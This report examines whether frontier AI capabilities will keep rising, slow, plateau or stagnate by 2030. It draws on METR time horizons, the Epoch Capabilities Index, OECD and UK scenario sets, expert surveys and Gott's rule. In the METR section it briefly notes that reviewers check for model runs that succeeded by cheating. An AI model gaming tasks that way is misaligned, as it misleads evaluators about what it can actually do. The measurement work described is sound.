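# Will AI capabilities keep rising, plateau or stagnate, and how much would today's AI change society?

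## What does it mean for AI capabilities to rise, plateau or stagnate?

AI products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn first from enormous amounts of text and then from practice at tasks. A few companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable ones. The *frontier* means the most capable systems at a given date, including unreleased ones that outsiders know something about. It has advanced quickly since 2023. Experts disagree about whether it will keep advancing and how far it will go.

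Nobody can know in advance whether AI capabilities will rise, plateau or stagnate, so a careful forecaster divides belief among several outcomes. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow expects rain on about three of every ten such days. If exactly one of the outcomes must happen, the credences in them add up to 1, so more belief in one means less in the rest.

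This report distinguishes four outcomes, much like the OECD's scenarios for 2030. In a *rise*, frontier AI improves at about its past rate or faster. In a *slowdown*, it still improves, but clearly more slowly. In a *plateau*, it improves for a while and then levels off, possibly far above today's level. In *stagnation*, it stays close to today's level for years.

### Level and rate

These definitions mix two things, how high the frontier stands and how fast it is moving, and a rough graph helps to keep them apart. The research institute Epoch AI places models of different years on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score was 174 in late 2026, according to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, and Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Four lines that start from 174 in December 2026 could then run like this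 (the figures are arithmetic, not forecasts):

| Path | Dec 2027 | Dec 2029 | Dec 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise: 14 points a year | 188 | 216 | 244 |
| Slowdown: 6 points a year | 180 | 192 | 204 |
| Plateau: 14 points a year until December 2029, then none | 188 | 216 | 216 |
| Stagnation: no growth | 174 | 174 | 174 |

In 2031, growth is zero on both the plateau and stagnation paths, but the plateau path is 42 points higher. That is nearly the gap between today's best models and GPT-4, which scored 126 and led the field in March 2023. The plateau path also stays above the slowdown path until the end of 2033. The rise and plateau paths are identical through 2029, so nobody measuring the frontier in those years could tell which of the two was under way.

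Each outcome also has to be defined for a specific date. If frontier capabilities rise until 2035 and then flatten, that counts as a rise in a forecast for 2030 and as a plateau in a forecast for 2040.

### The time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures the capabilities of frontier AI models by how long the tasks they can complete take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed this measure. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

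METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score as passed or failed. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where it lacks reliable human times, it uses expert estimates. The model then tries each task six times, with tools and a limit on how much text it may process, and reviewers look for runs that succeeded by cheating.

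That leaves a cloud of successes and failures, dense with successes among the short tasks and with failures among the long ones. METR fits a logistic curve through it, using the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, the curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · ln t

where a reflects the model's general strength and b how steeply its success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the t at which the right-hand side equals zero. For 80%, the odds of success have to be four to one, so the right-hand side must equal ln 4, and that happens at a shorter t. How much shorter depends only on b.

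The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be very wide. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By the formula, each doubling of a task's length cut the model's odds of success by about a third. The two horizons are far apart because the odds fell so gradually.

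The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability at all. Marcus is right for anyone deciding whether to hand a job to AI. His objection is weaker against the trend, because METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. METR has not directly measured the 99% horizon, which would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

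A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. METR's human testers are new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knows the project would often need much less time. A model with a five-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do everything a company's own staff do in five hours.

The growth has been steep. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023; 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024; 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026, with much longer tasks. According to figures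 from the update reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a person about a working week.

The doubling time has shortened. METR's 2025 paper put it at about seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. The November 2026 figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

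These rates are more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not cover the possibility that METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too. The working-week figure is even less certain, because most of the human times behind it are estimates.

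### What the ECI adds

The ECI covers a broader range of work than the time horizon, which covers mostly software. Epoch AI launched it with nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and it now combines more than 50. Epoch combines them because a single benchmark is informative only for a while, since at first every model fails it and later every model passes. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. Because models in the middle of the range have taken both the old, easy tests and the new, hard ones, the scale can compare models that have no test in common. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

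Epoch AI's current fit has a break in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year, while the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since the break. An earlier Epoch analysis put the break in April 2024, with about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The exact rates depend on where the break is placed, but the pace roughly doubled in both analyses.

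Epoch's line, extended to early December 2026, gives a score of about 169, with a 90% range from 165 to 175. The actual score of 174 is near the top of that range and about four months ahead of the line. One record model is weak evidence of a faster trend, but other evidence also suggests one. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's in-house version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR has concluded that progress at Anthropic now runs at very roughly twice its earlier pace.

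The two measures also agree fairly well. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the author and investor Ramez Naam writes that about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has tested. A rise of fourteen ECI points a year then amounts to 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which is close to what METR finds directly.

The conversion also shows that "rate" here refers, by convention, to proportional growth in the horizon, since a straight line on the ECI corresponds to a horizon that keeps doubling. If the horizon instead grew from one week by an extra working week every four months, it would double at first, then grow by a half, then by a third. That would be steady progress in hours but a slowdown on the ECI and in the sense used for the four outcomes.

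### False plateaus

Scores on a benchmark measured in per cent stop rising as they reach 100%, even if AI capabilities keep improving. Researchers call such a benchmark *saturated*. In May 2025, François Chollet and colleagues, the makers of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the benchmark's organisers, as relayed by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Later models can improve on that by at most 4.2 points, so a plot of this test alone would show a steep climb and then, from 2027 on, what looks like a plateau. Scores are still climbing on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, where the same model scores 70.3% on the standard set-up, eight months after a launch at which no frontier model reached 1%.

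Saturation flattens scores on ARC-AGI-2, but it makes METR's estimates imprecise, which can hide a plateau as easily as a sudden jump. METR estimates the task length at which a model's success rate drops to one half, so it needs long tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and its estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact. By May, METR had added a notice to its chart that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite then held 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those.

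A measure with plenty of room left to rise can mislead too, if it captures only one ingredient of progress. OpenAI has published figures for how well its models predict unseen text after *pretraining*, the first and broadest stage of learning. These figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's best ECI score rose from 126 to 155. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the gains came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning. Someone who relied only on the pretraining figures would have concluded in 2025 that progress had stagnated. Those figures have since begun to improve again.

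Flat scores on a test are evidence of a plateau in AI capabilities only if the best models still fail many of its tasks. The evidence is much stronger if scores on newer, harder tests flatten too.

### Capability and use

All of these numbers concern *capability*, what an AI system can do when used well, whether or not anyone uses it that way. After an earlier METR record drew attention, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a new record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over work to AI. Test scores can also overstate what a system does in an office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of the two models at the top of the ECI met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

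This is why the question has two parts. How far the frontier advances depends mostly on what happens in laboratories, chip factories and data centres. How much a given frontier changes society depends on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology's use through firms, households and public bodies, and on *adaptation*, the changes in organisation, skills, law and custom that let it have its full effect. Diffusion and adaptation could continue for many years even if the frontier stagnated tomorrow. A fast-rising frontier could also change little for a time if firms and public bodies were slow to adopt it.

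### Today's level

In this report, *today's level* of AI means the frontier as of December 2026. The leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. Such systems can do the equivalent of days of human work writing and debugging software, and they can build a valuation workbook or draft an investment memo from source files. They are much less reliable on tasks where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its own research, its staff judged none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

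Today's level of AI capability includes systems that most people cannot use. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. The companies also have stronger general models that they have not released, so the public scores are a lower bound on today's capabilities.

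"When well used" matters here as well, because GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 but 100% in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. Today's level therefore includes tools and working arrangements that already exist, even if few people have them. It does not include prices, which could keep falling even if capabilities stopped rising. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

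Older claims about "current AI" need a date. The best public model of December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 155 on the ECI, 19 points below today's best. A study that tested GPT-5.2 Pro therefore tested a model that trails today's best by about as much as the first reasoning models, from September 2024, trailed GPT-5.2 Pro.

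## Which scenarios for 2030 have been drawn up, and how likely are they said to be?

Four of the sets of AI scenarios published in 2026 describe the pace of progress in enough detail to compare. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In June, the British Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which officials can use to test policies against different futures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios and reports how likely 560 people thought each one was. *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a web page that the German appliedAI Institute keeps up to date, gives the institute's own probabilities for another three.

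| Source | Period | Scenarios | Low case | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD, February 2026) | To mid-2030 | Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates | The best systems of 2030 resemble those of 2025 | None |
| Karger and colleagues (March 2026) | To the end of 2030 | Slow, moderate or rapid progress | AI is a capable assistant | Economists' averages: 39%, 47%, 14% |
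| Government Office for Science (June 2026) | To 2030 | Progress slows (Slow Burn, Open Frontier), continues (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy) or takes off (Take-Off) | Progress slows, and AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | None |
| appliedAI Institute (August 2026) | 36 months | Plateau, continued pace, accelerated pace | Marginal improvement on the models of mid-2026 | 5%, 50%, 45% |

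The low scenarios differ in whether AI stagnates. The OECD's "progress stalls" is stagnation as defined above. Interfaces get easier to use and more people use AI, but the most advanced systems hardly improve after 2025. The appliedAI Institute's "plateau" is also stagnation, despite its name, but at a higher level of capability because its baseline is mid-2026. In the British set, AI keeps improving in both slow scenarios, and the Government Office for Science lists further gains in capability among its key findings.

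None of the four sets includes a scenario in which frontier AI capabilities rise for some years and then plateau. Hobbs and colleagues do mention the possibility of rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau, and they say their scenarios do not cover every plausible future.

The two slow British scenarios have equally capable frontier AI but very different outcomes. In Slow Burn, few organisations adopt AI, the economy gains little and security measures contain most harms. In Open Frontier, adoption is widespread, many people lose their jobs and security measures are less effective.

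The British office treats likelihoods as outside its scope, so having two slow-progress scenarios out of five doesn't imply a 40% chance of slow progress. For its original set, which it developed in 2023, the office combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, and experts chose five of the remaining 13 for being diverse and informative, not for being likely. The 2026 set uses much the same method.

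Hobbs and colleagues also assign no probabilities, because they consider the uncertainty too great. They interviewed nine specialists, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The performance these specialists expected in 2030 matched the scenarios "progress slows" and "progress continues", but they all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, including a stall for some and systems that surpass humans for some.

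Each OECD scenario has a historical parallel. Airliners became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. Discoveries of new antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones. Computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades, and the cost of sequencing DNA fell at an accelerating rate from 2000 to 2020. These cases show that progress in a technology can stall, slow, continue steadily or accelerate, but four hand-picked cases can't show how often each happens.

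### The OECD's arithmetic

In the OECD scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues also project the 50% time horizon for software. They start from METR's 2025 estimate of 137 minutes for GPT-5 and assume that the horizon doubles every seven months. (The text of their annex gives 217 minutes, apparently a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes, but their table has the correct figure.) Their evidence runs to October 2025, about 56 months before mid-2030, which leaves time for about eight doublings at that pace.

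The scenarios differ in how long each doubling takes. If the first takes 7 months and every later doubling takes q times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

7 × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q) months.

For "slows", q is 1.3. For "accelerates", it is 0.9. For "continues", every doubling takes 7 months, so n doublings simply take 7n months. Solving for n at 56 months gives the following values, which agree with the OECD's published ones after rounding down:

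| Scenario | Rule | Doublings by mid-2030 | Horizon in hours | OECD's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One doubling, then none | 1 | 4.6 | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 4.7 | 58 | 2 days |
| Continues | Each doubling takes 7 months | 8 | 585 | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time | 15.3 | About 90,600 | More than 1 month |

The OECD converts 585 hours to 24 days by counting 24 hours per day. METR measures tasks in working time, so 585 hours is nearly 15 forty-hour weeks. Hobbs and colleagues describe the "continues" scenario as one where AI does professional tasks that take a person roughly a month, but their number implies more than three months.

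In the "slows" scenario, the first four doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, and the fifth would take 20. The doublings slow but never stop, and the horizon grows roughly with the 2.6th power of elapsed time. That is much slower than exponential growth but far from a plateau.

In the "accelerates" scenario, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (7 months, then 6.3, then 5.7), so even an endless series of doublings would take only 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months. The formula therefore gives an infinite time horizon in about September 2031. This could mean that task length no longer limits what AI can do, but more likely the formula stops applying well before then. Hobbs and colleagues stop their projections at one month of 24-hour days because they think the time horizon is no longer a useful measure beyond that. Their rule implies the 90,600 hours in the table, about 45 years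 of full-time work, but they do not forecast that figure.

The date at which the projection reaches infinity depends almost entirely on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. If each doubling takes 30% less time, the projection reaches infinity after 23 months, in late 2027. At 3%, it takes more than 19 years. They estimate that AI would reach the abilities of the "accelerates" scenario in 2027 at 30%, in 2034 at 3% and in 2037 with no acceleration.

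These horizons are for a 50% success rate. At 80%, GPT-5's starting horizon is 26 minutes, so the same rules give horizons about five times shorter, at 52 minutes if progress stalls, 11 hours if it slows and 111 hours if it continues.

### How the projections have fared

The frontier passed the "stalls" value before the OECD published it, with Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours in late 2025.

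The "slows" scenario's value for mid-2030 is 58 hours by the formula, or 48 hours in the OECD's rounded figure. METR's November 2026 update puts GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours. At the update's doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier would reach the scenario's value in one to two months. It may have done so already, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are stronger than GPT-6 Astra.

The frontier is still far below the "continues" value of 585 hours, but it is well ahead of the OECD's path to that value, which puts the horizon at 7.5 hours in November 2026. It is also about a year ahead of the OECD's fastest scenario, "accelerates", which puts the horizon at about 8 hours in November 2026 and doesn't reach 40 hours until November 2027.

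Part of that lead could come from uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. But if GPT-6 Astra's true horizon were only 20 hours, the frontier would still be about seven months ahead of the "accelerates" path. The frontier was also ahead on the older tasks. In February 2026, every OECD path stood at little more than 3 hours, below the bottom of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6.

The gap is mainly due to the doubling time. The OECD used the average since 2019, but by 2024 the horizon was already doubling faster than that, so its "Progress continues" scenario meant a slowdown from the pace at the time. Starting from 40 hours, the frontier would reach that scenario's value in early 2029 if the horizon doubled every seven months from now on, and in early 2028 if it kept doubling every 3.6 months.

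The "stalls" scenario now needs a new starting point. One more doubling from 40 hours gives 80 hours, or two working weeks. If progress stalled today, AI would therefore be able to handle longer software tasks in 2030 than the OECD projected if progress only slowed.

This evidence doesn't settle which OECD scenario the world is in, because software is only part of each one. Hobbs and colleagues rate nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is human level, and give late-2024 systems a 2 or 3 on all of them. In the "Slows" scenario, language rises to 4 but robots and physical manipulation stay at 2. In "Continues", those two rise to 3. The time that a car can drive itself without human help has doubled only every 20 months, so software can be far ahead while self-driving improves slowly.

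Computer use has moved faster. In the OECD's "stalls" scenario, AI can complete three-minute tasks on a computer in 2030, an estimate based on the OSWorld benchmark. By August 2026 the appliedAI Institute had recorded a best OSWorld score of 73%, just above the human baseline of 72%, which suggests that the best AI systems have passed the three-minute level too.

### What the people surveyed expected

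Karger and colleagues wanted to separate disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy. They therefore wrote three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030 and asked respondents for the probability of each, then for economic forecasts under each. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. They were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 *superforecasters* (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public.

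The scenarios cover research, problem-solving, creativity, independent action and robotics:

- In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI handles almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Laboratories run by AI make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
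- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, and it compresses years of research into months or days.

AI counts as having an ability only if it can match the cost and reliability of people today. The ability doesn't have to be in use. Respondents estimated which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best overall match for AI in 2030.

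| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Middle half of answers, slow | Middle half of answers, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% | 17–60% | 7–20% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% | 17–60% | 5–20% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% | 30–66% | 5–15% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% | 20–60% | 5–25% |

According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, the average economist put the combined probability of the moderate and rapid scenarios at 61%. AI experts put it at 62%, superforecasters at 55% and the public at 59%.

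Opinions vary much more within the groups than between them. The groups' average probabilities for slow progress range only from 38% to 45%. The economists averaged 39%, but a quarter of them gave it 17% or less and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Who took part could also have affected the results. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 (about 3%) finished the survey, and the researchers then removed those who did not meet their criteria. They reweighted the economists by experience and continent to match the people invited, but this cannot correct for an unusual interest in AI among those willing to spend a day on the subject.

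The 39% covers both the slow scenario as described, in which AI is clearly useful and still improving, and every worse outcome, including no progress at all, because "slow" was the lowest of the three options. It is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a plateau or stagnation. An economist who gave 39% to "slow" might have given stagnation 2% or 30%, and the survey shows only that the figure was no higher than 39%.

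The best AI models may already have reached the software part of the slow scenario. Succeeding at half of all one-day jobs corresponds roughly to a 50% horizon of eight hours, and METR's estimate passed that in February 2026, the last month of the survey. The comparison is loose, because freelancers have to deal with clients who change their minds, and models on METR's tasks don't. In the moderate scenario, AI would have to succeed at nearly all five-day jobs, which requires much more than a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Today's level in software is therefore probably somewhere between slow and moderate. If AI stopped improving now, the world could still end up in the slow category in 2030, especially if robots lagged.

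### A second panel

A separate group of experts answered a shorter version of the same survey between 9 February and 2 March 2026. They belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, AI companies' staff and policy researchers every month. Karger and colleagues compare the two sets of answers in an appendix. These figures are medians, so they need not add up to 100%:

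| Group | Slow: main survey | Slow: LEAP | Rapid: main survey | Rapid: LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 40% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| AI experts | 30% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 41% | 26% | 10% | 15% |
| Public | 30% | 28% | 19% | 20% |

LEAP's experts were more confident of fast progress than those in the main survey. One obvious explanation is that most LEAP members answered later than most people in the main survey, so they had seen newer models. Another is that economists made up only 23% of LEAP's experts, compared with 57% of the main survey's.

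The mix of professions cannot fully explain the gap, because the two surveys' economists also gave different answers. Timing cannot fully explain it either, because LEAP's members already expected faster progress in June 2025, months before the main survey began. LEAP asked a large group of experts that month what share of a panel would choose each scenario for 2030, and the average answers were 30% slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid. The best evidence that timing did matter comes from the superforecasters. Both surveys recruited them for the same skill, but their medians for slow progress differed by 15 points.

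Karger and colleagues showed respondents the June result before the main survey, which could also have influenced their answers. If it moved those answers closer to LEAP's, the two groups' independent opinions differed even more than their answers did.

### Why 39% and 5% do not contradict each other

The appliedAI Institute gives its plateau scenario a probability of only 5%. This is compatible with the economists' 39% for slow progress. In the simplest case, the 39% would consist of a 5% chance that AI barely improves and a 34% chance that it improves slowly.

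That split is also too simple, because the two sources cover different periods and measure different things. The institute's 36 months end in August 2029, while Karger and colleagues ask about the end of 2030. The institute estimates how fast AI will improve from its mid-2026 level, while the survey asks which description fits the level AI has reached, regardless of where it started. The survey also counts cost, reliability and household robots, so rapid progress in software could still be rated "moderate". The survey averages many people's answers, while the 5% is one institute's judgement. The institute's staff follow a list of signals with the help of AI tools and review the results.

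The institute's three projections also leave no obvious place for a slowdown, although it presents them as covering every possibility. Its plateau means only marginal improvement, and its "continued pace" means roughly the pace of recent years. Frontier progress at half that pace would fit neither well. Part of the 50% for continued pace may therefore reflect an expectation of a slowdown.

Some of the appliedAI Institute's signals are out of date. It lists scores stagnating below 50% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 as a sign of a plateau, but it also lists a score of 84.6%, so this sign can no longer appear. The institute also cites a seven-month doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete and projects two-week tasks by 2029, but two working weeks is only one doubling from METR's latest figure. Newer numbers would probably shift some of the institute's probability from continued to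 accelerated pace. They would be much weaker evidence on whether 5% is right for a sudden stop, since fast progress in one year does not rule out a halt in the next.

A later plateau would barely affect which outcome either source recorded. If the frontier rose at its recent pace until December 2029 and then stopped for good, the institute would record "continued pace", because its period ends four months earlier. The expert panel would probably choose moderate or rapid progress, depending on how high the frontier had climbed. Neither source estimated how likely such a path is, so neither the 5% nor the 39% can be used as its probability.

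## How long should a trend be expected to last when its causes are poorly understood?

Someone who distrusts every expert on AI can still use a simple rule to estimate the probability that rapid progress will continue, based only on how long it has already lasted. The rule is crude, but it gives a starting point that requires no theory of AI. Anyone who knows something about the causes of progress, such as the limits on chips and electricity, should adjust the estimate.

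### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Astronomers assume that the Earth has no special place in the universe, because few places are special. Gott applied the same reasoning to time. A person who comes across something at a random moment has probably not arrived just after it began or just before it ends.

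Suppose that a trend has lasted T years and will last F more. The share of its life that has already passed is T / (T + F). If now is a random moment in that life, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if the share is no greater than T / (T + t), so

P(F ≥ t) = T / (T + t).

The probability is one half when t equals T, so a trend whose causes are unknown has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has.

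*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies this formula to AI. It dates the trend from 2019, which makes it about seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 22% (2/9), and within four years 36% (4/11). The essay illustrates the idea with two geysers. According to signs beside them, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else should not expect the first to erupt in the next hour, but the formula gives the second an 86% chance (60/70).

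This idea is also called Lindy's law, and people often state it as "things last, on average, as long again as they have lasted". Here "on average" could refer to the median or the mean. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that if the *mean* remaining life is proportional to age, lifetimes follow a power law, with many short lives and a few very long ones. If the mean remaining life equals the age, the chance of lasting t more years is the square of Gott's figure. A seven-year-old trend would then have a 40% chance of ending within two years, not 22%. Under Gott's own formula, the trend's median remaining life is seven years, but the mean is infinite because the very long lives raise it so much.

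Gott tested his rule on the 313 world leaders who were in power on 27 May 1993. At 95% confidence, the rule puts a leader's remaining time in power between 1/39 and 39 times the time already served. Gott reports in *Space Longevity* that this range was right for 94.55% of the leaders, with one case still open.

That is a good result, but it concerns a large group of leaders at different points in their careers. The rule can be right across such a group and still give absurd predictions for a single member, such as an even chance that a president who took office yesterday will be gone by tomorrow. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, concludes that Gott's proposal contains a grain of truth but lacks the universal predictive power Gott claims for it.

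The formula depends on which lifetimes seemed plausible before anyone looked at the trend's age. It holds exactly if a lifetime of 1 to 10 years was as likely as one of 10 to 100 years, or of 100 to 1,000. For AI, that assumption makes very long lifetimes too likely. The rule gives the present trend a 7% chance of lasting another 93 years, which is far too high, since 93 more years at METR's latest rate would mean about 300 more doublings of the time horizon. Over two or four years the error is smaller, but the rule still somewhat overstates the chance that the trend will continue.

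### Which trend, and since when?

The age of the trend is also open to dispute. AI has improved quickly since 2019, but the pace has changed along the way, and someone forecasting today's pace should count only from the last change. Epoch AI finds a break in September 2024, and METR counts the faster pace at Anthropic from October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Gott's rule gives very different answers for the three dates:

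| Start of the trend | Age in years | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 4 years | Lasts 4 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 22% | 36% | 64% |
| September 2024 | 2.2 | 47% | 64% | 36% |
| October 2025 | 1.1 | 64% | 78% | 22% |

The rows describe different trends, so they do not conflict. Some kind of fast improvement could well continue until 2030, even if the exact pace of the past year does not.

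A trend's start date is hardest to pin down when it is recent. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which its models improved steadily until Claude Mythos Preview jumped ahead in April 2026. Growth rises 1.86-fold (from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year) if the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold (from 15.7 to 67.4) if it is placed one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6. An analyst who picks the break after seeing the data can easily mistake one unusually good model for a new trend, and Gott's rule will then predict an early end to a trend that isn't real.

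The rule also doesn't predict what comes after the trend. A trend can end because progress slows or because it speeds up, and recent breaks in AI trends have been upward. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on three of four measures. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit best, though several accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. None of the eight curves had a ceiling, so the exercise tested for acceleration but didn't fairly compare continued growth with a plateau.

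A trend can end by speeding up or by slowing down, so anyone using the rule to set credences in a rise, a slowdown, a plateau or stagnation also needs to estimate how often each happens. The rule gives a 36% chance that the trend since 2019 ends within four years. If half of all such endings were speed-ups, the chance of slower progress would be 18%. Two recent breaks were both upwards, but two are too few to estimate the share of speed-ups.

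### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

A common objection to all extrapolation is that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. This is true of any process that faces a limit. During an epidemic, for example, infections multiply until few people are left to infect. The standard S-curve is the logistic,

f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where K is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and m the midpoint, at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. Well before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and

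f(t) ≈ K e^(−rm) · e^(rt).

This is an ordinary exponential. The ceiling K and the midpoint m appear only in the combined factor K e^(−rm), so early data can determine that factor without determining K or m separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later gives almost the same early curve.

A logistic curve lies below the matching exponential by the fraction f/K, its current value divided by its ceiling, so at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below. The table applies this to METR's 40-hour time horizon for GPT-6 Astra, with an initial doubling time of 3.6 months and arbitrary ceilings.

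| Ceiling | Shortfall from a pure exponential today | Time until the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 50% | None |
| 400 hours | 10% | 11 months |
| 4,000 hours | 1% | 24 months |
| 40,000 hours | 0.1% | 36 months |

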